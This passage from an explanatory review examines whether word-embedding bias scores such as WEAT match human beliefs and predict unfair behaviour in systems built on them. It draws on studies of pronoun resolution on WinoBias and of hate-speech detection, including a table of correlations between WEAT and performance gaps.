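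They also tested individual beliefs, because a claim about one word depends on accuracy at that level. For each identity, they checked whether the embedding ranked it correctly against the other identities that clearly differed from it in the survey. On average, 74.9 per cent of these comparisons were correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure is somewhat optimistic because they first chose the embedding and scoring method that best matched the survey on each dimension. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs, but it varied widely and was hard to predict for beliefs near the middle of a scale. The embeddings correctly ranked "thug" and "criminal", but not "liberal", by how strongly people associated each with Black Americans.

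Agreement between an embedding and a psychological test can also have more than one explanation. The review that misquoted the census result describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues scored 20 social groups for warmth and competence, using vectors from 600 billion tokens of web text. A leading theory of stereotypes predicts that the two qualities will be unrelated or opposed, but they were positively correlated in both the embeddings and the Implicit Association Test. The review takes this as evidence that embeddings capture implicit associations. Both methods may instead mainly detect whether people like a group.

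### Behaviour of systems built on embeddings

A score that describes beliefs well may not predict what a language system will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict unfair behaviour in systems that use the vectors. They made more and less biased versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings, either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then built a system on each version.

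One type of system decided whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The system is biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the occupation's stereotype. The other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and the researchers compared how well they did on tweets about different groups.

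WEAT did not correlate consistently with these performance gaps across all the conditions. For pronouns, the relationship was moderately positive with word2vec but absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT and the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets the system caught) rose together when the researchers had moved the vectors, but changed in opposite directions when they had altered the training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the finished system instead of relying on WEAT. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts, its original purpose.

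Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the comparison was often unfair. One of the WEAT tests compared mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations, so a weak correlation might only mean that the two tests measured different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took WEAT's words from the data used to test each system. For WinoBias, these were the occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the performance gaps.

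| Performance gap | WEAT with matching words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, by occupational stereotype | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, by gender of target | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, by dialect of tweet | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted the pronoun gap very well. But the two columns also differ in how the embeddings were altered. Katô and Miyao raised or lowered the bias using the matching words and similar ones for the first column, and the standard lists for the second. The high correlations therefore show that changing the vectors for these occupations changes both measures, but not that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings by how unfair the systems that use them will be.

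Matching helped little with hate speech detection. Stronger associations between a group and hateful words should make a detector flag more tweets about that group, which raises recall and lowers precision (the share of flagged tweets that are really hateful). All eight correlations for precision and recall had the expected sign, but only one was statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ because resolving a pronoun depends directly on the link between an occupation and a gender, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

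A similar dependence on matching datasets appears in newer language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a bias measure that had correlated strongly with system behaviour when both came from the same dataset. Calculating the measure on WinoBias instead eliminated the correlation (r² = 0.025).

Removing bias from one list of words may leave it in others. Joseph and Morgan examined vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. For the occupations in the original study, the remaining gender scores barely correlated with people's beliefs (0.05), but for the 57 identities in the new survey, the correlation was still 0.4. Even a WEAT score of zero on exactly the right words does not guarantee a fair system. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, systems built on such embeddings still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias. F1 combines precision and recall and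 runs from 0 to 1.
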